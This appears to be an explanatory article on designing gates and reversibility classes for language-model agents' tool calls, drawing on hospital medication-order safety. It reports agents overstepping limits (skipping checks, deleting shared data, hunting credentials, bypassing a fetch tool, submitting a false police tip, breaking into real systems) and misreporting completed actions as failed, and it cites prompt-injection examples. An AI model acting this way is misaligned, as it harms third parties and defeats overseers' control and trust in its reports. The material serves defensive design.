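# Designing safeguards for language model agents that take real-world actions

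## From a model's decision to a real-world effect

A language model agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal by requesting a series of actions, such as running a command, editing a file, sending an email or paying an invoice. The model itself produces only text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it information and carries out its requests. Mistaken requests can cause serious harm, so developers place checks between a request and its execution. Hospitals faced a similar problem when they moved drug and test orders from paper to computers. Medical researchers have since tested many of the resulting checks, some in randomized trials, so drug orders are a useful comparison for agents' requests.

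### The path of a tool call

Suppose a company's support agent receives a message from a customer who paid a $40 bill twice. The harness sends the model the message and a list of available tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it accepts. The model responds with a tool call, which is a structured request for software to carry out. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* specifies that a call from a Claude model contains an identifier, the tool's name and an object holding the inputs. Here the tool might be "issue refund", and the inputs might be an account number and the refund amount.

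A model's request to make a payment does not itself move any money. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The application's code reads the request, performs the operation and sends the output back. The model then makes another call or ends its turn, and it may repeat this loop hundreds of times on a long task.

*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), a paper on agents in shared data systems, calls the line between the model's choice and the event the "execution boundary." The paper argues that enforcement is possible only there. An instruction in the prompt acts earlier and only changes what the model is likely to request. As evidence, the paper cites tests of a filter for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Models restrained only by a prompt made unauthorized calls at rates of 48.5% to 68.5%. Listing the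 permitted tools in the prompt lowered the range to 4.0% to 37.0%. When the filter removed forbidden tools from the registry before the model could discover them, the rate was zero.

Attempts and executions therefore need separate counts. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a test in which researchers put a forged record into the text that the models read. Three older OpenAI models then attempted a forbidden call in 99.4% to 100% of trials. The software that ran the tools rejected every high-risk call that lacked a signed token, so none of the forbidden calls was executed. The paper points out that this result follows from the way the check works, whatever the model does. Claude Haiku 4.5 never attempted a forbidden call, so its trials did not test the check. The software carried out between 97.5% and 98.2% of authorized deletions.

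A gate is any check that runs after the model proposes a call and before the harness executes it. It can consist of fixed rules, a second model or a person. For the refund, the rule-based gate in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) would work through four questions in order:

- Does the policy list this tool at all?
- Is the account among those the policy allows?
- Is the amount a finite real number within the permitted range?
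- Does the call carry a trusted idempotency key, a label by which the payment system can recognize a repeat of the same request and avoid paying twice?

A "no" to any of these questions blocks the call, as does an error in the check itself. The paper's main criticism of existing agent frameworks is that they stop after the first question. For example, an agent may be allowed to issue refunds in general but not to refund a particular account.

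The call next needs a credential, the key or token that the outside system accepts as proof of authority. A developer can keep it in the harness, out of the model's reach, and attach it only after the call has passed the gates. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes six steps that tie authority more closely to the individual action. The host puts the proposed action into a standard form, checks whether the source of each field had authority over that field, and compares the action's effects with the exact effects authorized. It then issues a permission valid only for this action, exchanges that permission for a temporary right to execute, and executes the action through a single controlled channel. Permission to email one recipient therefore cannot be used to email another.

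The outside system may have its own limits, such as a bank's daily cap, which apply even if every gate in the harness has failed. Once that system has acted, the gates can do nothing more, and the only option is to repair the effects, if the action allows it. Sometimes the harness cannot determine whether the action took place. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, handles this by counting every approved attempt against the agent's quota, including attempts with an unknown outcome, and it rolls nothing back.

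Finally, the result returns to the model. A safeguard can act here too, because the result is text that may influence the next call. *Agenra* notes that a trusted retrieval tool can still return text an attacker wrote. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe in the company's coding agent that scans file contents, web pages and other tool outputs, and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to redirect the agent.

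All of this applies only when the developer's own code executes the call. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the developer's application usually receives the record after the operation has run, too late for a gate in the developer's harness to stop it. For these tools, the developer's main decision is whether to enable them.

### The path of a drug order

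*Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer from PSNet, the US government's patient-safety site, divides the route from prescriber to patient into ordering, transcribing, dispensing and administration. Its example is heparin, an intravenous drug that prevents blood clots. The dose depends on the patient's weight because too much heparin causes bleeding and too little allows clots to form.

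The prescriber opens a patient's record and selects the drug, dose, frequency and duration. Order-entry software may compare the order with the patient's allergies and other drugs. (With paper orders, a clerk or pharmacist first had to read the handwriting.) A pharmacist checks again for allergies and interactions, then releases the drug. A nurse brings it to the bedside and follows the rule of confirming the five "rights": patient, drug, dose, route and time. PSNet's *Medication Administration Errors* (2018) also uses these five to classify mistakes. The patient can catch errors too. In one example from PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a nurse hands a man's pills to his roommate, who notices that they are the wrong pills and tells the nurse.

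| Stage | Tool call | Drug order | What a safeguard can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request | Model names a tool and its inputs | Prescriber selects patient, drug and dose | Narrow the choices on offer |
| Automatic check | Rules in the harness | Order-entry software | Block or warn |
| Second opinion | Checking model or person | Pharmacist | Reject or query |
| Authority | Credential | Prescriber's login and licence | Withhold permission |
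| Execution | Outside system acts | Nurse gives the drug | Apply a last limit or identity check |
| Return | Result goes back to the model | Laboratory results, patient's condition | Screen the text; detect harm early |

Order-entry software seems to reduce medication errors. Nuckols, Smith-Spangler and colleagues (2014), in *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, pooled 16 hospital studies and found 54% fewer medication errors with software than with paper. Six of the studies also counted injuries from such errors, and these were 53% lower with software. Thirteen of the 16 compared a hospital before and after it adopted the software, so other improvements over the same years may account for part of the difference. Systems with automated advice on allergies and drug interactions did not differ significantly from systems without it, so it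 is unclear how much the warnings contributed.

### Blocks, warnings and error rates

A forcing function is a design that makes the wrong action impossible or a needed step unavoidable. Wan and Bolton, in *A Taxonomy of Forcing Functions for Addressing Human Errors in Human-machine Interaction* (2021), give the example of cars that will not start unless the gas cap is in place, so that nobody drives off with the nozzle still in the tank. This is an interlock, a forcing function that blocks an action until a stated condition holds. Pharmacy software that will not fill an order until someone enters the patient's weight and allergies is also an interlock. Similarly, a harness might block an agent from altering a database until it detects a backup less than an hour old.

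Wan and Bolton recommend the least restrictive design that still prevents the error, because people need room to improvise when something unforeseen happens. This advice only partly applies to agents, because they can improvise in ways the safeguard is meant to prevent. After a check failed before a software deployment, one agent in Anthropic's incident log retried with a flag that skipped verification.

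Hospital software distinguishes blocks from warnings. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, describe a soft stop, here called a soft alert, as one that usually asks the user only to acknowledge a message before going on. A hard stop is a block that the person or agent placing the order cannot dismiss alone; the prescriber may have to call a pharmacist, for instance. If a harness rejects a deletion but accepts the same call again with "confirm" set to true, and the model can set that value, the rejection is a soft alert because the model can dismiss it alone.

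A near miss is an error caught before it does harm, such as a wrong heparin dose that the pharmacist notices before dispensing. PSNet also counts errors that were harmless only by luck. The narrower meaning is more useful for judging safeguards, because a lucky outcome isn't evidence that a check worked.

Two rates describe how well a gate performs:

- miss rate = harmful actions the gate lets through ÷ all harmful actions proposed
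- false alarm rate = harmless actions the gate blocks ÷ all harmless actions proposed

Engineers also call these the false-negative and false-positive rates. Making a gate stricter usually lowers the miss rate and raises the false alarm rate. The false alarm rate is a share of harmless calls, which normally far outnumber harmful ones, so even a low rate can make most blocks unnecessary. If a gate with a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 1% checks 10,000 calls, 10 of them harmful, it will block 8 harmful calls and about 100 harmless ones. More than nine in ten of its blocks will be unnecessary.

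### Wrong target, wrong action, wrong parameter

*A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) classifies hospital order errors by how clinicians correct them. A clinician places an order, cancels it within minutes and places another. If the new order is for a different patient, the first was placed for the wrong patient. A different drug or test for the same patient indicates a wrong order. If only one detail changed, such as the dose or frequency, the clinician had entered a wrong parameter.

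Anthropic reports an equivalent case for each kind of error. When a user told an agent to "cancel my job", the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job may have been the wrong target and someone else's work. Another agent chose the wrong action when it prepared to post a script on an outside website to share it for debugging, where a private channel might have been enough. The deployment with the skipped verification is an example of a wrong parameter, since the software and destination stayed the same and only a flag changed.

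Some errors fit more than one category. When a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning disused lines of development in a code project, it moved to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. This could be a wrong target or a wrong action. In other cases, no version of the action would have been correct. An agent that hit a login failure and began searching the computer for other credentials should have stopped and asked.

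The classification is still useful because catching each kind of error requires different information. A refund limit blocks a $40,000 payment but allows a $40 refund to the wrong customer. A list of approved accounts blocks payments to strangers, but it doesn't show which of two approved customers the user meant. Wrong-patient orders pose the same difficulty, since an ordinary dose of an ordinary drug raises no suspicion until someone asks who it is for.

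### The Swiss cheese model

No single check catches everything, so hospitals and developers use several. The usual picture of this arrangement comes from the psychologist James Reason, who compares each safeguard to a slice of Swiss cheese (*Human error*, 2000). Every slice has holes that open, close and move, but a hole in one slice normally does no harm because the next slice is solid at that point. Harm occurs when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Reason traces the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the patient or system. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers built in earlier, perhaps years before, such as an alarm nobody trusts or a ward with too few staff. In an agent, a misread instruction would be an active failure, and a credential that grants far more access than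 the task requires would be a latent condition.

The Swiss cheese model is easier to recall than to apply. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) surveyed 85 people, mostly health-care quality specialists, who considered themselves familiar with the model. When asked how to make the system safer, 89% chose plugging a hole but only 32% chose adding a slice, although the model implies both equally. The model also provides no numbers. How much another slice helps depends on whether its holes line up with those in the other slices, which can't be determined from the diagram.

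### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

In both paths, a decision becomes a structured order with separate fields, and software holds the complete order before anything happens. What medicine has learned about blocks and warnings at that point should be relevant to agents, but it is not a proven method. In *Patient Safety in the Era of AI* (2026), a commentary for the National Academy of Medicine, Austad, Fontaine and colleagues write that the overall rate of patient harm has been hard to change, despite successes such as fewer infections acquired in care.

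One difference between drug orders and agent actions is speed. A drug order passes through several people, and the method of Spector and colleagues works only because clinicians often notice their own mistakes within minutes. In that time, an agent can propose an action, see it executed and take ten more that depend on it, so the harness has to provide any pause for reconsideration. According to the National Academy of Medicine commentary, agents are likely to speed up feedback loops within health care and create new dependencies between its parts.

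An agent may also obey instructions planted in the text it reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. If a patient's chart contained a note saying "ignore the dose limit", an agent might comply, whereas a pharmacist would call someone. Anthropic names four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: excess initiative, honest mistakes, prompt injection and goals of the model's own, though the company had not seen the last in practice. Hospital checks mostly address honest mistakes and, to a degree, excess initiative, because they rely on the prescriber wanting the order to be right. An attacker can search for an action that a gate will pass, so the gate may miss far more under attack than its miss rate on honest mistakes suggests.

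The prescriber's training and licence also matter. When a hard stop sends a doctor to a pharmacist, two people with professional knowledge discuss the case, including the doctor's reasons, and either can lose the right to practise. A model has no licence to lose, and it can write a fluent justification for almost any action. Anthropic therefore removes the agent's own explanations from what its checking model receives, leaving only the user's messages and the proposed calls.

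## The errors that safeguards must catch

To choose safeguards, a designer needs to know which errors occur and how often. Self-reports are the easiest source to get but are unreliable, because people report few of their mistakes and agents sometimes misreport theirs. Hospitals got far better numbers once researchers searched the software's record of orders. For agents, the evidence comes from company incident logs, searches of past runs, and tests that give an agent a reason to overstep.

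### Finding errors in the order log

Suppose a doctor orders potassium for one patient at 10:02, cancels the order at 10:05, and at 10:06 orders potassium for the patient in the next bed. The first patient never received the drug, so probably nobody files a report. The hospital's software has logged all three steps, though, and together they suggest that the doctor had the wrong patient's record open. The retract-and-reorder measure is a database query that searches for this sequence. To count as a wrong-patient event, it must have three parts:

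1. A clinician places an order for a patient.
2. The same clinician cancels it within 10 minutes.
3. Within the next 10 minutes, the same clinician places the order for a different patient.

The versions for wrong orders and wrong parameters follow the same pattern. All of them exclude computer-generated orders and batch orders, such as flu vaccines for a whole risk group.

A sequence in a log is only indirect evidence of an error, so researchers telephone the clinicians. Spector and colleagues describe a procedure in which a program searches for new events every 30 minutes, and an interviewer calls within six hours to ask what happened, without pressing for an admission. Two clinicians then independently classify each event, counting doubtful ones as non-errors. For the wrong-patient version, interviews confirmed 76% of the flagged events as errors, according to *Our Impact*, Columbia University's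 summary of its patient-safety research. Some of the rest were coincidences, such as when a clinician cancelled a duplicate order and then ordered the same thing for another patient.

The measure detected more than 5,000 wrong-patient orders in one year at a large academic medical center, or 58 per 100,000 orders. One in six providers had placed at least one. Earlier estimates based on voluntary reports were about nine a year at the average hospital. The academic center's larger volume of orders can hardly explain a gap of several hundredfold.

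The interviews also changed the accepted explanation for these errors. In focus groups and surveys, the errors had been attributed to clicks on the neighboring name in a patient list. When interviewers reached clinicians soon after the event, they found that such clicks accounted for only 10.6% of the errors, so a redesigned patient list would have addressed about a tenth of them. Interruptions accounted for 80.6%.

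### A year of cancelled orders

Spector and colleagues applied the same idea to their health system's orders from 2018. Clinicians placed 21,401,986 orders that year and cancelled 385,965 of them (1.8%) within 30 minutes, or more than 1,000 a day.

| What the log suggests | All cancelled orders | Medications | Other orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong parameter | 112,114 (29.0%) | 81,506 (31.4%) | 26,577 (21.0%) |
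| Wrong patient | 11,537 (3.0%) | 5,764 (2.2%) | 5,773 (4.6%) |
| Wrong order, error without a new order, or no error | 262,314 (68.0%) | 171,901 (66.3%) | 94,444 (74.5%) |
| Total | 385,965 | 259,171 | 126,794 |

(The published subtotals put about 4,000 orders in a different row from the overall column, and the accompanying text gives the wrong-patient share as 3.6%.)

Orders with a wrong parameter outnumbered orders for the wrong patient by nearly ten to one, so a hospital that checked only patient identity would miss most of the classified errors. Clinicians cancelled 4.7% of medication orders and 0.8% of other orders, perhaps because a drug order has more details to get wrong. Among the medication orders with a wrong parameter, a quarter had a new dose, 15% had a new frequency, and half were classified as "other or unknown."

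The largest row combines orders for the wrong drug or test with errors that needed no replacement and cancellations for good reasons, such as a new laboratory result, so the table gives no separate count of wrong orders. The other rows are also unconfirmed patterns, although the frequency pattern held up well in a preliminary analysis, in which interviews confirmed 130 of 151 events (86%). Shorter time limits raised that share to 90% but cut the number of events found by more than half.

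### Errors nobody noticed

The measure's main weakness is that it misses any error the clinician did not notice. If a doctor orders potassium for the wrong patient and doesn't realize it, the log contains one ordinary order. The true rate therefore depends on the share of errors that clinicians notice in time, which nobody knows. If they notice half of their wrong-patient orders, the true rate is about twice the measured one, and if they notice a tenth, it is about ten times as high. Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, reviewed 15 American studies and found very little on how clinicians catch their own errors.

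The query also misses errors that somebody else corrected. In one study in the review, pharmacists cancelled nearly half of the mistaken medication orders. Current versions of the query also miss orders with two changed details, and any error that reached the patient.

Spector and colleagues defend the use of near misses by arguing that they have the same causes as harmful errors and occur up to 100 times more often, which provides enough events for a randomized trial. The researchers distinguish execution errors, in which a clinician has the right plan but clicks on the wrong drug or forgets a step, from planning errors, in which the plan itself is wrong. A doctor who clicked on the wrong drug may see it on the screen a moment later, but one who believes that a tenfold overdose is the correct dose has no reason to cancel it. The measure therefore probably finds a much larger share of execution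 errors than of planning errors, which makes the argument more convincing for execution errors.

This limits its use for agents. A developer could run the same query on a harness's logs to find actions that an agent reversed and then repeated with one input changed. But the agent that tried to cancel the job with the most similar name had requested exactly the deletion it had decided on. Most of the agent errors described below are planning errors like this one, and an agent may never reverse them, so the query could miss them.

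### Four causes of dangerous actions

Two of the four causes on Anthropic's list, overeager behavior and honest mistakes, are easy to confuse. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. It might use a credential it happened to find, or delete something that seemed to be in the way. An agent that makes an honest mistake is wrong about what an action will affect. For example, it might mistake a shared database for a test copy. The other two causes are prompt injection and a misaligned model, one with a goal of its own.

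Anthropic's incident log includes cases of agents deleting branches on a shared server, uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and trying to restructure a live database. The company attributes all three to overeager behavior, but it also says the branch deletion resulted from a misread instruction, which sounds more like an honest mistake. The case of the job with the similar name is also hard to classify, because the agent took the initiative in guessing which job the user meant and may also have guessed wrong. Someone who saw only the tool call could not tell whether overeagerness or a mistake had caused it.

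The distinction matters more when choosing a remedy, because better information can prevent an honest mistake. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested agents on business tasks, about half of them in settings where the action was not authorized. The agents nearly always read something before acting, but in 32.8% of the unauthorized settings they did harm before they had read enough to decide. Two OpenAI models usually looked up the policy first, and their rates were 7.2% and 9.7%.

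Among runs in which the agent gathered enough evidence, the four strongest configurations made the right decision in at least 97% of unauthorized settings, compared with only 54.7% to 60.3% for the Doubao-Seed models. Which runs fell into this group depended on the agents' own behavior, so the comparison doesn't prove that more reading would have prevented the other errors. But it suggests that an interlock requiring a policy lookup would help some models much more than others.

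The later findings in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) are harder to classify. The report covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic identified two recurring problems. One was biased reasoning, in which Claude tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real. The other was recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

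The models in these cases were pursuing the task they had received, not a goal of their own. But they disregarded evidence that they were wrong, so "honest mistake" is too generous. A gate that relies on the agent's own judgment of whether a system is real, or whether a file is a test copy, would have failed here.

A similar problem arose in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the cyber safeguards Anthropic applies to its generally released models were off. The task was to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data, so the rate is weak evidence of how often agents doing office work would exceed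 their scope.

### How often agents exceed their authority

A user asks an agent which emails could be deleted, and the agent deletes some promotional messages while making the list. The user loses nothing of value, but had asked only for suggestions. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this kind of behavior, whether or not it does damage.

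The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and UNC-Chapel Hill, began with 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. For each case, they recorded the instruction, what counted as finishing the task, and the specific actions that were out of bounds. They then varied the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure to produce 286 tasks in ten fields, including finance, travel and health care.

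Pressure on the agent took 14 forms. Some came from the instruction, which might be vague or conflict with a standing setting. Others came from the surroundings, for example when the permitted route took more steps than a forbidden shortcut, or when someone without authority made the forbidden action sound reasonable. Two of the 14, a planted command and a forged approval, were malicious.

Nothing in the test environment blocked the forbidden action, and every task could be completed in a permitted way. A simulated user answered questions and refused improper proposals, but never volunteered where the limits were. The team ran every task once for each combination of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model judged the results, and a human reviewer agreed with its verdicts on authorization in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

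Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and harness. Overall, the rate was almost the same at low effort (19.3%), at high effort (19.1%) and among runs that completed the task (19.1%). The harness mattered for some models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which overstepped in 13.5% of runs in one harness and 18.9% in another.

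Zhang and colleagues go too far in writing that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorization in one. They built the tasks from known failures and put pressure on the agent in each one, while many ordinary tasks presumably involve no such pressure. However, the judge counted only forbidden actions listed in advance, and no run lasted more than 35 turns, so the study would miss other violations and any that develop over days.

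Comparisons within the study are more informative than the overall rate. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5%) than under a malicious injection (17.6%). A defense aimed only at injections would therefore miss a large share of the problem. Attackers are still a serious concern, because the planted text in the study was fixed and a real attacker can keep revising it.

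Another 91 pairs varied the consequences. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the forbidden action would do direct harm and in 20.8% when it would not. The difference could be due to chance, and higher stakes evidently did not make the agents much more careful. More than a third of all the violations did no direct harm, and a gate that checks only for direct harm would let them through. A developer therefore has to decide whether an agent exceeding its authority counts as harm in itself before measuring a miss rate.

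Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and field. Asking still may not have caused it, because agents may ask more often in tasks where the limits are easier to see. The simulated user was also always available and never tired of questions.

### The effect of stating the limits

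Other tests have found both similar and much lower rates. *SNARE* (2026), which generates coding tasks designed to bring out overeager behavior, found it in 19.51% of harmless requests across 20 pairings of agent and model. The near match with Zhang and colleagues is probably a coincidence, since each rate depends on how tempting the researchers made the tasks. *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026) found that two versions of GPT-5.6 never used a forbidden tool in 840 runs. With no violations in a group of 84 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3.5%.

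The office agents had explicit rules about what was off limits, which may explain part of the difference. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list forbidden actions, so an agent must usually infer the limits from context. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that isolates the effect of stating the limits. When researchers removed a statement of the authorized scope from the prompt, the share of runs in which Claude Code took unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%.

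Stating the limits takes little effort and seems to help a good deal. It does not replace a gate, because the models in the earlier tool-filter tests often made unauthorized calls when only a prompt restrained them. Users also cannot foresee every action worth forbidding.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes what happened when Claude models reached real sites. The company groups the cases into four kinds:

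- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It calls most of the behavior "persistence," meaning that Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Under the earlier classification, this is overeager behavior, like that of the agent that retried a deployment with the safety check turned off. A gate's refusal may prompt the agent to look for another route. For example, a fetch tool that refuses certain addresses offers little protection if the agent can reach the same page through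 a shortened link.

In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model used its tip form to submit an invented tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic notified them in October, nearly 12 weeks later. They found the tip in the site's records, labeled as spam, and it had never reached an investigator. Either a confirmation step before any form submission or a rule against submitting forms on outside sites during tests could have stopped it.

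The report does not give an incident rate. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic published neither the number of incidents nor the number of runs it reviewed, and that no outside party had verified the findings. Anthropic says its new monitoring tools blocked every case it described, but it has cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that the tools work reliably.

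### Searching agent logs

Anthropic found most of these cases by reviewing records of past runs, which is more reliable than asking the agents. *The Agent Knew* (2026) describes agents that take an unauthorized action and then ask permission for it as though it were still pending. When the user refuses, the agent reports that it could not complete the action, although the action has already succeeded. The misreports continued even when researchers showed the model the true activity log. A count based on agents' own reports would therefore be too low, much like the count of nine wrong-patient orders a year. Developers should instead count the calls that the harness executed.

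Log searches also miss incidents. Anthropic first looked for break-ins like those in its September assessment by having an AI agent scan about 141,000 records of security tests for cases in which Claude might have had internet access. The search overlooked a set of records that contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first pass flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Unlike retract-and-reorder, a log search can find errors that nobody noticed at the time, provided a model recognizes them.

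### Matching causes to gates

A gate can catch an error only if it has the information that would expose it. That information is the job's owner in the case of the job with the similar name, and the user's request in the case of an overeager deletion.

| Cause | Example | Likely error types | Gate that could see it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overeager behavior | Retrying a deployment with the safety check skipped | Wrong action, wrong parameter | Rule layer, for tools and settings that no task should need; otherwise a checking model or a person who compares the call with the user's request |
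| Honest mistake | Cancelling the job with the most similar name | Wrong target, wrong parameter | Interlock that looks up the owner or confirms that a database is a test copy; confirmation step that shows the exact target |
| Prompt injection | Sending passwords to a web address planted in a file | Any of the three, often wrong target | Rule layer with a list of approved recipients; checking model that does not read the planted text |
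| Misaligned model | Choosing harmful actions that look routine | Any of the three | Rule layer with strict limits on access and amounts, which apply whatever the motive; checking model, if the call itself looks suspicious |

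## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Reading the wrong file usually wastes a second or two, but deleting the wrong storage volume may destroy a company's records. A harness that put the same gate in front of both calls would be too strict for reading or too lax for deleting. Developers can avoid this by sorting calls before they choose gates, for example by whether the effects can be undone.

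Undoing an action's effects takes more than rewinding the agent. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context from the state of the world. A harness can always roll back the context by cutting off the latest text, but it can roll back the state of the world only in part. For example, a developer can erase all record of a sent email from the agent's context, but the recipient still has the email.

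### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a scale from R0 to R4, with a suggested policy for each class.

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1 | Restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
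| R3 | Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort; the class also includes changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | No recovery or compensation exists | Never act without authorization |

A call belongs in R1 only if exact restoration is possible, which requires three things:

1. A version history or a saved copy records the prior state in full.
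2. The actor already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A call is not R1 if, for example, an audit log shows exactly which settings the agent changed but the agent lacks permission to change them back. If a call has several effects, the one that is hardest to undo determines the class. The class assumes that the tool works as requested, so it does not cover the risk of a bug in the tool.

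The R1 policy of acting first and notifying later works only if someone receives the notification, and agents are unreliable at sending it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes tests in which tools gave agents an incomplete view of the relevant records. The agents were more likely to act when the action could be undone. In one version of the test, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the runs where they acted. The harness should therefore send the notification itself.

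### Six calls

Applying the definitions to ordinary calls gives the classes below, several of which depend on facts about the deployment.

**Reading a file** is R0 because it changes nothing. But some tools that appear only to read can also write. For example, one browser tool searches a web page and can save the results to a file. An AI assistant helping to review the classes overlooked that option and suggested R0 for the tool.

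**Editing a file with a saved copy** is R1 if the harness confirms, before the edit, that it has saved the old version. If the save fails, the call gets the class it would have had without a copy. In the tests by Waghmare and Sufi, that class was R4 and the harness withheld the edit. The copy protects only the file, so if the edit also triggers a script that deploys new software, restoring the copy does not undo the deployment. Restoring the copy can also erase anything a colleague has added to the file since it was saved.

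**Issuing a refund** is R2 at best, because the company can't exactly restore the earlier state once the customer has received the money. The cost is bounded if the company can charge the $40 back for a known fee or is willing to write it off. If it has to persuade the wrong customer to return the money, recovery depends on that customer and the call belongs in R3. Waghmare and Sufi caution that a refund or delete command does not by itself show that all the consequences are bounded. Their reviewer declined to rate two payment tools, one for setting up recipients and one for converting currency, because there was too little evidence about how they worked.

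Sending an email to an outsider is R4. The agent can delete the message from the sent folder, but it cannot make the recipient forget the contents or delete any copies the recipient has made. The specification therefore forbids developers from assigning a lower class to a disclosure, however good the backups are. Side effects are harder to classify. If an agent moves a meeting and the calendar automatically notifies the guests, the specification classifies the action by the calendar change, which the agent can reverse, but someone who counted the notification could reasonably choose R4.

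**Revoking access** is R3, even if one command would restore the permission, because the specification puts all changes to access in this class. If an agent locks an engineer out for an hour during an outage, restoring the permission does not recover the lost hour. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that R3 mixes two ideas, recovery that needs a person and certain kinds of effect that may be quick to reverse.

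**Deleting a storage volume** is R4 if there is no backup. With a tested snapshot, the agent may be able to recover the data, but any service that used the volume would be down in the meantime. Because this changes availability, R3 seems more appropriate than R1. The snapshot also has to survive the deletion, since some storage systems remove a volume's snapshots along with it.

### Arguments, environment and unknown calls

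As these cases suggest, a tool's name is not enough to classify a call. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier starts with the class of the tool's broadest effect, then checks the inputs against an ordered list of rules and applies the first one that matches. If an input is missing or no rule matches, the call keeps its original class.

Rules that lower an action's class need particular care. In the database query language SQL, a command that begins with SELECT can call a function that changes data, so a rule that treats every such command as read-only would be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi therefore recommend rules that recognize a specific harmless form of a call, and advise against rules that only check that dangerous words are absent. Their software chose the expected class in all 738 combinations of rule and input that they tested, but they had derived the expected classes from the same rules, so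 the result shows only that the software follows the rules.

The same action can be reversible in one environment and irreversible in another. When the researchers closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, they could recover the text by reopening the tab in the Chromium and Firefox setups they tested, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor, which allows formatting, was lost in all three. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) gives a similar example for files. A write is reversible if it passes through a buffer that the harness can roll back, and irreversible if it bypasses the buffer, even if the file and the new contents are the same.

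A call that the classifier does not recognize gets R4, because rating a destructive call too low can cause irreparable loss, while rating a harmless call too high leads to an unnecessary request for approval. A lenient default would also let an agent bypass the gates by switching to an unlisted tool after a refusal.

Another approach is to compute a tool's reversibility class from what its code can reach. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system in which every tool reaches files, networks and other resources through a fixed set of interfaces. Each interface is rated for how well the system can undo its effects, and a tool inherits the least reversible rating among the interfaces it uses. The tool's author can assign a less reversible rating, but the system won't start if the author assigns a more reversible one. An interface without a rating counts as irreversible.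 This removes the need to trust a tool's description, but it works only for tools written for that system.

### Safety labels in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents get their tools from outside suppliers through the Model Context Protocol, which lets a supplier attach four safety labels to each tool. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post explains what they mean:

- **read-only:** the tool does not modify its environment (default: false);
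- **destructive:** its changes may destroy something, where other tools only add (default: true);
- **idempotent:** a client can safely repeat the call with the same inputs (default: false);
- **open-world:** the tool interacts with outside parties or systems (default: true).

The defaults are as cautious as the R4 rule. A client should assume an unlabeled tool might destroy data and contact outsiders, although according to the post, clients vary in how strictly they do this.

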